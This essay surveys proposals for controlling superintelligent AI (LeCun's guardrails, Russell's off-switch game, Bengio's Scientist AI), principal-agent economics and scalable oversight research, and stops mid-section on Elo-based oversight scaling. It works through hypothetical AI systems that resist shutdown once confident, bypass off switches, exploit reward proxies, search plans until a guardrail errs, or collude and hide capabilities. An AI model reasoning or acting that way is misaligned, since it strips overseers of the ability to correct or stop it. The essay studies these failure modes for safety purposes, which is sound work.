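Searching for the best plan makes such errors more dangerous. The robot might consider 1,000 fast routes, all with a true harm of 0.20, and its world model might wrongly predict less than 0.05 for 10 of them. The guardrail would exclude the other 990. If all 10 remaining routes are faster than the lift, the robot will choose a harmful route, even though its world model was right about 99 per cent of the routes. A more capable machine would probably make fewer errors, but it would also search through many more plans.

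LeCun recognizes this difficulty, and his list of unsolved problems includes planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain. One remedy in his lecture is to plan for the worst case. If the world model estimates the harm of plan A at between 0.03 and 0.30, the robot treats it as 0.30 and takes the lift. This helps when the estimated range reflects the model's uncertainty, but not when the range is narrow and wrong. If the model were very uncertain, worst-case planning would also rule out nearly every plan, and the hospital would stop using the robot.

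LeCun's preferred kind of world model, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), adds another risk. It predicts a summary of what will happen and leaves out details that nobody could predict, such as the texture of a carpet in an unseen room. The guardrail can check only what the summary contains, so the model must be trained to keep every detail that matters for safety, including some that seem irrelevant during training.

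Even with a perfect world model, someone has to define harm. In LeCun's 2022 paper on the design, a module called the intrinsic cost determines what the machine finds good or bad, and LeCun suggests including hunger (a low battery), pain and curiosity. Byrnes points out in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that these motives could work against control. For instance, a robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to secure a power supply that nobody can cut off. He argues that removing the three motives would not solve the problem, because the machine may need curiosity to learn, and because a useful aim such as designing a better solar cell can lead to the same behaviour.

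LeCun also suggests social motives, such as enjoying people's company and praise and disliking their pain. He doesn't say how to build them, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People rate video from the robot's cameras on how much joy, praise, company and pain each frame shows. Developers then train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and install it in the cost module. The robot could get high scores by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin, because they would be in no pain and would keep thanking it.

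Byrnes doesn't claim a robot would necessarily do this, and an engineer who had read his essay would add a rule against it. He is more worried about errors that nobody has thought of. The network has learned from ordinary scenes, so its ratings of very unusual ones may be badly wrong. A machine that can invent new technology can create such scenes, and its planner searches for whatever the network rates highest. In one of his milder examples, the robot discovers that films with certain odd textures get extremely high ratings, and it plans to watch them on a loop.

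LeCun replies to this kind of worry that people already know how to write objectives for others, because they write laws. He told TIME that this similarity makes guardrails less difficult to design than people have claimed. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use the same comparison to argue that the problem is hard, because people who gain from a loophole work hard to find it. The record of lawmaking supports both views. Laws work tolerably well, but mainly because courts interpret them and parliaments amend them after somebody finds a loophole, whereas a guardrail has to stop a plan the first time the machine thinks of it.

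Amending a guardrail may also be harder than amending a law. LeCun's 2022 paper says the cost module must be immutable, and neither learning nor anyone outside the machine should be able to modify it. This protects the module from tampering, but in the 2019 exchange with Russell, LeCun had said that people must be able to change a machine's objective when bad effects appear. Perhaps he means that owners could replace the module between versions but not while the machine is running. They would then need to be able to stop the machine, so its plans would have to let them do so.

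A fixed cost module could also go wrong as the rest of the machine learns. If the module reads the world model's internal summary, and the world model keeps changing how it summarises things, the module may misread it. Warehouse staff who were told never to touch shelf 12 would have the same problem if their manager kept renumbering the shelves.

In the talk that Digital Watch reports, LeCun said that designing the objectives and guardrails was an unsolved problem but not an infeasible one. Starting with simple machines, as he proposes, would probably reveal many faults, but a machine about as clever as a rat would not find the plans that worry Byrnes most.

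### What LeCun's side has built

By late 2026 developers had built parts of this design. The investment research firm Sacra reports that Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video and can plan a robot's actions without prior training on the task. LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which says it aims to build world models that let a system plan its actions "subject to safety guardrails". The intended uses of these models include robotics, healthcare and industrial process control, where model predictive control already has a good record.

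heise online's *World model instead of LLM* reports that the company has raised 890 million euros and that its first partner is Nabla, which makes software that writes up doctors' conversations with patients. According to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, an Arabic news report that relays TechCrunch, the co-founder Michael Rabbat said that AMI Labs was still researching and building. The company had not disclosed any product plans or a timetable.

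World models and some planning therefore exist, but the guardrails meant to make a very capable machine safe are still only a goal. LeCun has not become more cautious. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026) reports that he repeated his view of language models at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026 and presented JEPA as a better path to human-like intelligence. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he was just as confident two weeks later. If JEPA proves to be the better path, the limits of language models will no longer be a reason for calm, and the guardrails will have to work.

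### The off-switch game

Russell starts from the opposite assumption, that people will never manage to write down everything they want. He and three colleagues at Berkeley therefore studied a machine designed to do what a person wants and to allow for being wrong about what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot that must choose whether to take some action. The robot can bypass its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and giving the human a chance to press the switch.

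Suppose a gardening robot is wondering whether to cut down an old pear tree. It thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that its owner wants the tree gone, in which case cutting it down is worth +10 to her, and a probability of 0.4 that she loves the tree, in which case it is worth −10. The robot wants whatever is best for her, so it compares the expected values:

acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

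switching itself off: 0

deferring to an owner who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the owner knows whether she wants the tree gone and the robot doesn't. If she wants it gone, she lets the robot carry on and it gets the full 10. If she loves the tree, she presses the switch and nothing is lost. The robot's aim and its uncertainty lead it to accept being switched off, so nobody has to add a rule requiring it to.

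For the gardening robot, being switched off is evidence that it was about to make a mistake, much as Thorstad suggested a request to stop might be. This gives it a reason to leave its switch alone, which the coffee robot, with its fixed objective, did not have.

This works only if the owner's decision depends on what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth half of 2, or 1, so the robot would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random press to a lightning strike, which gives the robot no information about the tree.

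Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, deferring to the human is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad. This improves on an earlier attempt by Soares and others to change a machine's objective so that it would let people switch it off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that method could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

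### When the machine stops deferring

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the owner presses the wrong way one time in five. If she wants the tree gone, she now lets the robot cut it down only 80 per cent of the time, and if she loves it, she lets the robot cut it down 20 per cent of the time. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−10) = 4

This is still better than 2, so the robot defers. But suppose it has watched her for a month and is now 95 per cent sure that she wants the tree gone. Acting at once is worth 9 and deferring only 7.5, so the robot does better by going ahead without giving her a chance to stop it.

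More generally, let p be the robot's confidence that the action is good and e the chance that the human errs. When the good and bad outcomes are equally large, as they are here, acting beats deferring whenever

p > 1 − e

The robot stops deferring once it is more confident in its own judgement than in its owner's. If the owner is wrong one time in five, this happens when the robot's confidence passes 80 per cent.

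By then the robot would have little reason to obey the switch even if she pressed it. A robot that is 95 per cent sure she wants the tree gone would expect her to press by mistake in 0.95 × 0.2 = 19 per cent of cases, and because she loves the tree in 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 per cent. After she pressed, it would still be about 83 per cent sure (19/23) that she wanted the tree gone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which it seems right for a machine to withhold an off switch. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child turn it off, because the car has quite good information about what it should do and the child is a poor judge of how it is doing. Most people would agree, but a superintelligent machine might have similar grounds for not letting adults turn it off.

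Their own model of error is more favourable to humans than a flat rate of one in five, because it assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. By their formula, someone who errs one time in five when 10 points are at stake would err only about once in a million when 100 are. This is plausible for a choice between two restaurants, but someone asked to approve a superintelligent machine's plan for the national electricity grid might be least reliable when the stakes are highest. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption as typically unrealistic and works out what the robot will do for any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error.

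A later paper, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), cites the "problem of fully updated deference". According to this objection, a machine defers because it still has something to learn from people, and it loses that reason once it has learned enough. Russell's supporters can reply that a machine that has really learned what people want no longer needs an off switch. In the garden example, when the robot is rightly 95 per cent sure, acting serves its owner better, by 9 points to 7.5.

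The reply depends on the word "rightly". People want an off switch mainly for when the machine is confident but wrong. Suppose the robot's designers assumed that people value a tree only for its fruit and shade. The pear tree gives neither, so the robot soon becomes sure that the owner wants it gone. She loves the tree because her grandmother planted it, but the robot gives no weight to that possibility. When she runs out to press the switch, the robot concludes that she has made another mistake.

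Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the robot can learn what the owner wants only from whether she presses the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, study that source and decide for itself. Suppose the robot starts out 60 per cent sure and could read her letters, from which it would draw the wrong conclusion one time in ten. Disabling the switch and reading the letters would be worth 5, while deferring to an owner who errs one time in five would be worth 4.

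A designer could keep the robot deferring by making it less sure than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its doubts match the real uncertainty. Extra doubt makes it more willing to defer but less able to choose useful actions, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from, which would be very large for a superintelligent machine. The results concern a single decision in a mathematical game, so a developer would still have to get a trained network to hold doubts of the right kind and size.

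### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio and his colleagues would avoid the problem of choosing a machine's goals by building a machine that has none, which they call Scientist AI. Its world model would generate theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would learn to explain why people say and do what they do, rather than learning to imitate or please them as a chatbot does. Bengio and his colleagues argue that it could therefore understand liars without becoming one, as a scientist who studies deception can.

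The system is supposed to keep several theories in mind, which partly answers the problem of the mistaken world model. Suppose it is checking a proposed action. One theory, with a probability of 0.9, puts the chance of serious harm at 0.001, and another, with a probability of 0.1, puts it at 0.5. A machine that relied on the more likely theory would report a negligible risk. Scientist AI would report the average:

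0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

If people had set the maximum risk at 1 per cent, the system would block the action. Acting as a guardrail for machines that do have goals is one of three uses that Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI. It could also help scientists with their research, or help people design more intelligent machines safely.

A system that only makes predictions can still influence events. If it announced that a bank would probably fail, customers might withdraw their money and cause the failure. A system that learned to make its forecasts come true would have something like a goal. Bengio and colleagues would prevent this by asking the system to predict what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no effect. This removes the incentive to influence events, but it makes some answers less useful, because people live in the world where the forecast has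 been published.

Bengio and colleagues also expect the system to become safer as developers give it more computing power. Its training has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with today's models, some of which have become more deceptive with more training. The argument is attractive, but any real system will fall short of that solution. Developers would need to know that the remaining errors were ordinary mistakes and did not come from a hidden aim.

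### Whether a useful machine needs objectives

LeCun's argument for his own design is also an objection to Bengio's. In his Harvard lecture, he said that objectives drive the behaviour of people and animals, and that useful assistants will have to plan actions to fulfil an objective. He also thinks objectives are how people can control a machine, because whoever sets the objective it must satisfy can steer it. On this view, removing a machine's objectives would make it less useful and no easier to control.

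Bengio and colleagues accept that many human tasks require agency, meaning the ability to pursue goals by acting on the world, but they deny that science is one of them. If one theory predicts that a new alloy will crack at 400 degrees and another predicts that it won't, the system can identify heating the alloy as a test that would distinguish between them, and a person can then run the experiment. For tasks that do need an agent, they would have Scientist AI supervise it. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that Bengio also envisions building and auditing more capable systems on top of the honest predictor.

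Bengio and LeCun are partly talking about different things. Scientist AI does have an objective in the sense that training improves the accuracy of its probabilities. Bengio wants to avoid a finished machine that prefers some futures to others, whereas LeCun wants a machine with such preferences, as long as people choose them. Bengio's reply works well for research, where people often need only an answer. It works less well for the hospital robot, which has to carry the blood sample.

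When Scientist AI serves as a guardrail, the two designs look similar because in both, a machine predicts the results of a plan and blocks it if the predicted harm is too high. But LeCun puts the planner and the predictor in one machine, while Bengio wants to train the predictor separately so that its predictions aren't biased towards the plan. Even then, an agent could propose 1,000 plans until the predictor underestimated the harm from one. People could limit the number of attempts, but that would make the agent somewhat less useful.

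They would also have to set the limit for a whole series of actions. If the guardrail allows any action with a risk of at most 0.1 per cent, and an agent takes 1,000 actions at that limit, the chance that none of them causes serious harm is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. LeCun used the same calculation against language models, and it fits better here because serious harm is often irreversible.

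Scientist AI is also easy to turn into an agent. A programmer could ask it which of a hundred actions was most likely to double the money in an account by Friday, have another program carry out the top answer, and repeat. The result would be an agent with a goal, even if the predictor had none. Bengio and colleagues would filter out answers that broke ethical guidelines, but someone who controlled the system could remove the filter.

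Goldman reports that Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that he was "very confident" people could build AI without hidden goals, but that even a safe method could become "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands. LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop the idea, has therefore appointed a board to help decide whom to work with and how to share the research. The board cannot decide what other companies build. Bengio has complained that they invest in agents for the "fast buck", and he thinks the commercial pressure to do so is irresistible. This pressure is a problem for premise 4 even if his design works.

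### What people would have to get right in advance

People might ask a machine for a plan to cool the planet, and the quickest plan might turn the sky orange. Russell used this as an example of a side effect that nobody would think to forbid.

LeCun's machine might correctly predict that its plan would turn the sky orange and carry out the plan anyway, because its designers had not counted the colour of the sky as harm. To prevent this, they would have had to mention the sky's colour or define harm broadly enough to cover it, and the machine's world model would also have had to be accurate.

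Russell's machine does not need such a list. It would ask as long as it thought there was a reasonable chance that people cared about the sky, and as long as it trusted their answer enough. Its designers would have to give it a wide enough range of initial guesses about human preferences and a fairly accurate estimate of how often people make mistakes. The people answering would also have to understand what they were approving. They might well approve the plan if the machine described it only as "a change in atmospheric scattering".

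Scientist AI would have to give honest probabilities, and people would have to ask it the right question. It might correctly say no if asked whether the plan would injure anyone, but it would probably say yes if asked whether most people would object to the results. The second question is much better because it would reveal the problem even if nobody had thought of the sky. LeCun could put the same question into his guardrail, so the advantage comes as much from the question as from the lack of goals. People would still have to decide how much objection was too much.

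A developer could combine the three designs by using a predictor without goals to estimate the harm of each plan, a strict limit to exclude the worst plans, and a person to decide whenever the estimate was uncertain. This would probably be safer than any one of them, because uncertain plans would go to a person instead of going ahead unreviewed. But the limit and the decision to consult a person would depend on the same estimate. If the predictor were wrongly confident that an orange sky would bother nobody, a plan that would turn the sky orange would pass the limit and no person would see it.

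## Whether the less intelligent can control the more intelligent

LeCun's guardrails, Russell's off switch and Bengio's predictor all require people, or a simpler system that people trust, to judge the plans of a machine that may think much better than they do. Many pessimists consider this hopeless because they know of no case in which a less intelligent party kept control of a more intelligent one for long, but optimists can think of several. Such cases are a guide to AI only if people would have the same kind of power over a machine as the less intelligent party has in the example.

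### Gorillas and humans

Russell calls the pessimistic comparison the "gorilla problem", according to a Cato Institute review of his book *Human Compatible*. Gorillas are far stronger than people and quite intelligent, but their survival depends on what people decide about forests, mines and poaching. Russell wrote in 2019 that chimpanzees, too, survive only because "we deign to allow it".

A gorilla has almost no influence over the people who make these decisions. It can't bargain, vote or go on strike, and it can't find out that a mining company has applied for a licence, so it relies on people who happen to like gorillas.

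In the debate the Future of Life Institute published, Pinker objected that comparisons of this kind assume that anything smarter than people will compete with them. He is right that intelligence alone need not lead to competition. But most of the farmers and miners who took the gorillas' land had nothing against gorillas and wanted the land for something else. A machine could harm people in the same way if its task required something people needed.

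The main weakness of the comparison is that gorillas did not make humans. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Want to Ensure AI Never Threatens Humanity?*, an essay in defence of LeCun, describes a hypothetical monkey in control of a human. The scene is absurd mainly because humans evolved with goals of their own. If humans had no purpose except to help monkeys, the monkeys might do rather well. So the gorillas' fate is a warning about what happens to a weaker party that has no say in the stronger one's goals, whereas people do have a say, though an imperfect one, in machines' goals.

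Russell also uses chimpanzees to answer the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, yet people control them. A machine could likewise be worse than people at some things and still end up in charge.

### A baby and its mother

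Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, says a mother and her baby are "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He wants developers to give AI systems maternal instincts, so that the systems care about people as a mother cares about her child.

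A baby can influence its mother very effectively by crying, because she is reluctant to let it cry. But she decides whether it has its vaccinations, when it goes to bed and which country it lives in, so the baby has no lasting control over her. Hinton seems to accept this. TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying that people need AI mothers and not AI assistants, because "an assistant is someone you can fire" and nobody can fire their mother. He is proposing that people should be safe without being in control.

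People would be safe only if the machine really cared about them, and Entrepreneur reports that Hinton did not know how to build such an instinct. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes him calling the idea "the best I can do here, so far". He does have a good argument that the instinct would last once built. A mother who loved her child would refuse a pill that made her stop, and a caring machine would refuse a similar change for the same reason. But a machine with a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people would also refuse to let them correct it, thinking it was protecting them.

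Hinton said that most of these machines, but not all, would keep their instinct, so the caring ones would have to protect people from the rest. LeCun expects well-behaved AIs to police bad ones in much the same way. The comparison also leaves out that children grow up and their mothers gradually hand decisions over to them. In his Toronto slides, Hinton instead described machines that would help people to reach their "full but rather limited potential".

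### A manager and cleverer staff

LeCun made a more cheerful comparison, telling an Nvidia conference that everyone would have a staff of superintelligent systems (Shibu, 2025, *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’*). He said he liked working with people who were smarter than him.

This kind of control exists. A hospital manager who cannot perform surgery can be in charge of thirty surgeons. The surgeons need their salaries and licences, cannot operate without the hospital's nurses and equipment, and can each be in only one place at a time. The manager cannot judge an operation by watching it, but she can compare the death rates of the surgeons' patients, ask another surgeon for an opinion, and call the police if she suspects a crime.

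Few of these controls would work on a machine. It would not need a salary, and the threat of prison would not deter it. People could dismiss it by switching it off or withdrawing its access, but only while it could not prevent them. A second opinion helps if it comes from a different system, but a copy of the same model would probably make the same mistake. Two systems with common aims might also cover for each other, as surgeons occasionally do.

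However, developers can test and retrain a machine more thoroughly than any hospital could test and retrain a surgeon. LeCun would add that a machine, unlike a surgeon, need not have ambitions of its own. But then people would be relying on the machine's design, and the example of managers and staff would add little support.

The intelligence gap in the example is also small. In a short conversation, a surgeon can explain to the manager why a patient died, and the manager can follow most of it. Nobody knows whether a superintelligent machine could explain its plans to people as clearly, even if it tried.

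### Citizens and corporations

Danny Hillis, whom Russell cited against Pinker for his view of the fossil fuel industry as a kind of AI, thinks people already live among superintelligences. In *Emergences*, Hillis (2019) describes corporations and nation states as artificial things built to serve people. In his view, these organizations have developed goals that do not quite match those of their founders, shareholders, employees or customers, and no individual can control them.

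His reason is Ashby's law of requisite variety, on which Chin and colleagues also rely. If a regulator has R responses and faces D kinds of disturbance, then in the simplest version of the law

number of possible outcomes ≥ D / R

Suppose a company could annoy its neighbours in 1,000 different ways, and the town council has 10 different sanctions. Under this version of the law, the council can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 100. But this version assumes that any given response has a different result against each disturbance. A court order to close the company has the same result against all 1,000, so the council could control the company crudely without understanding it, just as the owner of a chess engine can unplug it.

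A company may be hard to close because people depend on it. Hillis wrote in *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015) that organisations serve people only imperfectly, but that without them people could not even feed themselves. A superintelligent machine that ran the food supply would be hard to switch off for the same reason, even if its switch worked perfectly.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, pointed out to Hillis that people became healthier and had fewer accidents as corporations and states grew. Hillis agreed that people are not powerless, but he thought technology was tipping the balance of power towards corporations. Gopnik's point is strong evidence that imperfect control over something very capable can be good enough for a long time.

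Pinker's reply about fossil fuels is that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. If he is right, the industry did not outwit the public, because voters could have taxed the damage and mostly chose not to. That is somewhat reassuring about corporations, since voters had real power over the industry, but less reassuring about AI, since people might also fail to use their power over a convenient machine.

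Citizens also have a check on corporations that they would lose with machines, because corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order, talk to a newspaper or stop working. Hillis observed that this check is already weakening. Employees could once ignore a company policy that was unkind or made no sense, but when the policy is built into software, they often cannot solve a customer's problem even if they want to. A company staffed entirely by AI systems would have nobody to overrule the software, unless its designers had built the systems to refuse.

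### What economists know about cleverer agents

In economics, an agent is someone who does a job for another person, called the principal. The agent usually knows things that the principal does not, and may want different things. Economists have studied for decades how much the principal loses as a result.

Suppose a homeowner wants a builder to mend her roof. The job will cost him 60 if the beams are sound and 100 if they are rotten. Both are equally likely, and only he can tell which it is. If the repair is worth 150 to her, she should offer 100, because he will always accept and she will gain 50. If she offered 60, he would accept only if the beams were sound, and her average gain would be 45. At a price of 100, he earns 40 more than the job costs him when the beams are sound, and economists call this extra an agency rent.

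If the repair is worth only 120 to her, she gains 20 by offering 100 and an average of 30 by offering 60, so she should offer 60. But then, if the beams are rotten, the roof stays broken, even though mending it would have been worth more than it cost. Economists call this kind of loss an agency failure.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used this research to criticise the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who fears that people could gradually lose control to systems that pursue easily measured goals or seek influence. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that economists have not found smarter agents to be more of a problem, other things being equal. Most of their models already assume a perfectly rational agent, and the rents are still modest. The builder, for example, earns 40 because of what the owner doesn't know about the beams, and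 he would earn no more if he were a genius. A second builder who could see the beams might bid the price down to about 60.

Hanson expects rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI systems do twice as much for people, they may also take twice as much, which leaves people better off. Christiano would be right only if the losses grew so much faster than the benefits that people ended up worse off.

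Hanson's critics reply that the models leave out the danger. In the roof example, the owner knows that the builder can only mend the roof or refuse. If he could also copy her keys and sell the house, the figure of 40 would not include that loss. Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows what the agent can do, but people worry about superintelligence partly because it might think of actions that nobody else has. The models also assume that courts will enforce the contract. The agent is often perfectly rational in these models, but the principal usually is too. Critics who searched for models with a principal less rational than the agent found only two.

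They also distinguish an agent's income from how the agent spends it. A builder who earned an ordinary 40 on each of ten thousand jobs could buy up half the town, and no model of roof repairs would predict that. Hanson accepts that AI systems might earn more than people and eventually own most capital, but he considers this a separate worry from Christiano's.

Hanson found these replies too easy, because anyone can dismiss a theory by pointing out that it rests on assumptions. He thinks that if ignorance of the agent's possible actions matters so much, his critics should model it. Some economists doubt that they would learn much from such models, because anyone who assumes that the agent has a disastrous option unknown to the principal has already assumed the disaster. This leaves critics of Hanson's kind of optimism without an economic model that predicts a catastrophe, though Hanson's models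 cannot rule one out.

Hanson also qualifies his claim with "other things being equal." The factors he says make agents harder to manage include hidden actions, noisy information about results, and easy coordination among agents. Thousands of copies of one AI model, working faster than anyone can read, would probably pose all three problems, even if their intelligence alone did not make them harder to manage.

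One of Hanson's examples is a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs ministers to run the kingdom. He doubts that cleverer ministers would leave the child worse off. English history has cases on both sides. Henry III became king at nine, and William Marshal, an exceptionally able regent, saved the throne for him. Edward V became king at twelve in April 1483. His able uncle Richard, whose job was to protect him, took the crown in June, and the boy disappeared. Both boys had very little control over the men who governed for them, and depended on those men's loyalty and on whether other powerful adults would resist a usurper.

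Human employers get similar help from law and custom. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a machine's objective to a contract, which can never cover every situation. Law and custom supply the missing terms in human contracts. A builder hired to mend a roof knows that he may not remove the chimney, even if the contract doesn't say so. Developers would have to build machines that fill the gaps in the same way.

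Researchers have since applied the economists' framework to language models. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, a 2026 paper, argues that economists had already described much of what safety researchers call scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals. In 2023 Phelps and Ranson found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would override the wishes of the person they were acting for in a simple online shopping task. The conflict in the economists' models can therefore arise without superintelligence, though this finding doesn't show how large the losses would become.

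### Intelligence and power

Intelligence is different from the power to make things happen. Pinker relies on this distinction when he describes a superintelligence without human help as a brain in a vat, and in the same essay he supports it with evidence from politics. Authorities burned heretics and guillotined writers when the latest means of communication was a quill, and today the countries with the most advanced technology tend to be the freest. If better technology gave rulers more power over people, repression should have grown over the centuries instead. Pinker attributes nearly all of the difference in repression to norms and institutions.

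His evidence is a good reason not to assume that a new capability already gives its holder power. But institutions restrain rulers partly because rulers need soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. A ruler with enough capable machines would need fewer of these people.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's capability from its power, or ability to change its environment, and want people to focus on limiting the power. People have always become more powerful by using tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to use AI the same way. They recommend familiar precautions such as audits, monitoring and giving a program access only to what its task requires. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and supervising AI.

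For example, an AI payroll assistant might be brilliant at finance but able only to read one spreadsheet and draft a list of payments for a clerk to approve. However clever it was, it could not empty the company's bank account directly. This protection works whatever the assistant's motives are, which is a great advantage when nobody can reliably tell. It still requires software that enforces the limit and a clerk who keeps checking the list, even after a year without mistakes.

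Critics answer that people are already giving AI systems access and authority, because this makes the systems more useful. If the assistant can make the payments itself, the clerk saves an afternoon every month. In the 2020 debate, Russell gave the example of social media algorithms. He said they are very simple and do not know that human beings exist, but they determine what billions of people see and read every day. These algorithms have great power and almost no intelligence, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right to distinguish power from intelligence. But people gave the algorithms this power because it was profitable, and they could do the same with a much more intelligent system.

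A machine can also gain power from its access by acting faster than people can respond. Russell recalled that in the first Gulf War the Iraqi army was paralysed because it could not respond as fast as the American army made decisions. This could have happened even if the Iraqi commanders were just as intelligent. If an assistant can make 10,000 payments in a minute, a monthly audit would find the losses only after they had happened, but an automatic limit on the daily total would still cap them.

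The volume of work causes a similar problem in AI research, where developers use AI systems to write code and run experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports finding no research on how human oversight could keep up with so much output. If people cannot check everything themselves, they will have to check only samples or rely on weaker AI systems they trust.

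### Training a strong model with a weak one

Scalable oversight methods are ways of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Nobody can test these methods on a superintelligence yet, so researchers test them with a weak model in place of the humans and a stronger model in place of the superintelligence.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model that learned from a weak model's answers would copy them, mistakes included, or do better than the weak model.

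*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the three steps of the experiment. The researchers first train a small model on correct answers and measure its score. They then train a large model on the small model's answers, some of which are wrong. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. The share of the performance gap recovered is

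PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

If the weak teacher scores 60, the strong ceiling is 80 and the student scores 70, the student has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 50 per cent, of the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would score 60 and recover none of it.

A student can outdo its teacher because it has learned a great deal before the lessons begin. Suppose the teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative and makes mistakes at random. The student can't find a pattern in the mistakes, but it already has a good idea of what praise looks like, so it tends to learn the rule the teacher was trying to follow. If the teacher always mistakes sarcasm for praise, the student may learn that pattern too.

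Burns and colleagues found that student models usually did better than the weaker models that taught them. On language tasks, a version of GPT-4 trained by a model at the level of GPT-2 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. This required an extra term in the loss function that rewarded the student for trusting its own confident answers. The method worked less well for training models to judge which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to what developers need for safety.

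The result also depends on the size of the gap between teacher and student. *Co-Supervised Learning*, a 2024 study of image recognition, used the old network AlexNet as the teacher and stopped its training at different points. The student recovered a good share of the gap when the teacher was nearly as good as the student's ceiling, but the share fell steadily as the teacher got worse. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation in which the main limits come from the weak teacher and the training objective. A student that trains for too long on its teacher's answers starts to learn the teacher's mistakes.

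Even a good share can leave many errors, since the student with a score of 70 is still wrong 30 times in 100. Developers also could not calculate the share for a superintelligence, because they would need correct answers to questions that no human can answer. The experiments also use students that try to learn, so they do not test what would happen with a student that wanted to hide what it could do or to appear obedient during training.

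### Helping a weak judge through debate

Another method, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is to have two strong systems argue for opposite answers while a weaker judge decides between them. If one system makes a misleading argument, the other has a reason to expose it, so the judge doesn't have to spot every trick alone.

The idea has mathematical support. Suppose a judge who barely knows the rules of chess wants to know whether White can win from a certain position. There may be too many lines of play for anyone to check, but if one debater chooses White's best moves and the other chooses Black's, the judge has to look only at the final position. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the general result, which is that with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class includes many puzzles that would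 take a computer an astronomical amount of time to solve by any known method. Real debaters are not perfect, and many questions that matter to people don't have a final position that a judge can look at.

Early experiments with people were encouraging. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about stories they could not read, but the debaters could quote from the text. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. A year later, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges answered correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate.

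In both studies the judges were at a disadvantage mainly because they had not read the story, and a quotation can fix that. It is harder to help a judge who has read everything and still does not understand it. *The Oversight Game* reports that in a 2024 study weak models could judge strong ones under some conditions, but not when the gap in ability became too large.

The comparison with a single adviser may also make debate look better than it is, because the experimenters made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) removes this requirement. A stronger model proposes an answer, a critic comments on it, and a weaker judge gives it a score that developers could use in training. The paper reports that debate helps in this setting too. This is useful because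 developers need good scores more than good verdicts on stories.

A newer experiment is less encouraging about weak AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 paper, keeps the debater the same and varies the judge. The researchers tested every judge on the topic beforehand to distinguish what it already knew from what it learned in the debate. Non-expert humans improved, but weaker models did not. This is a hopeful sign that people can supervise systems that know more than they do. However, people are slow, and a developer checking millions of answers would probably need AI judges for most of them.

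### Success rates by size of gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the gap. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. The expected score of the weaker player is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

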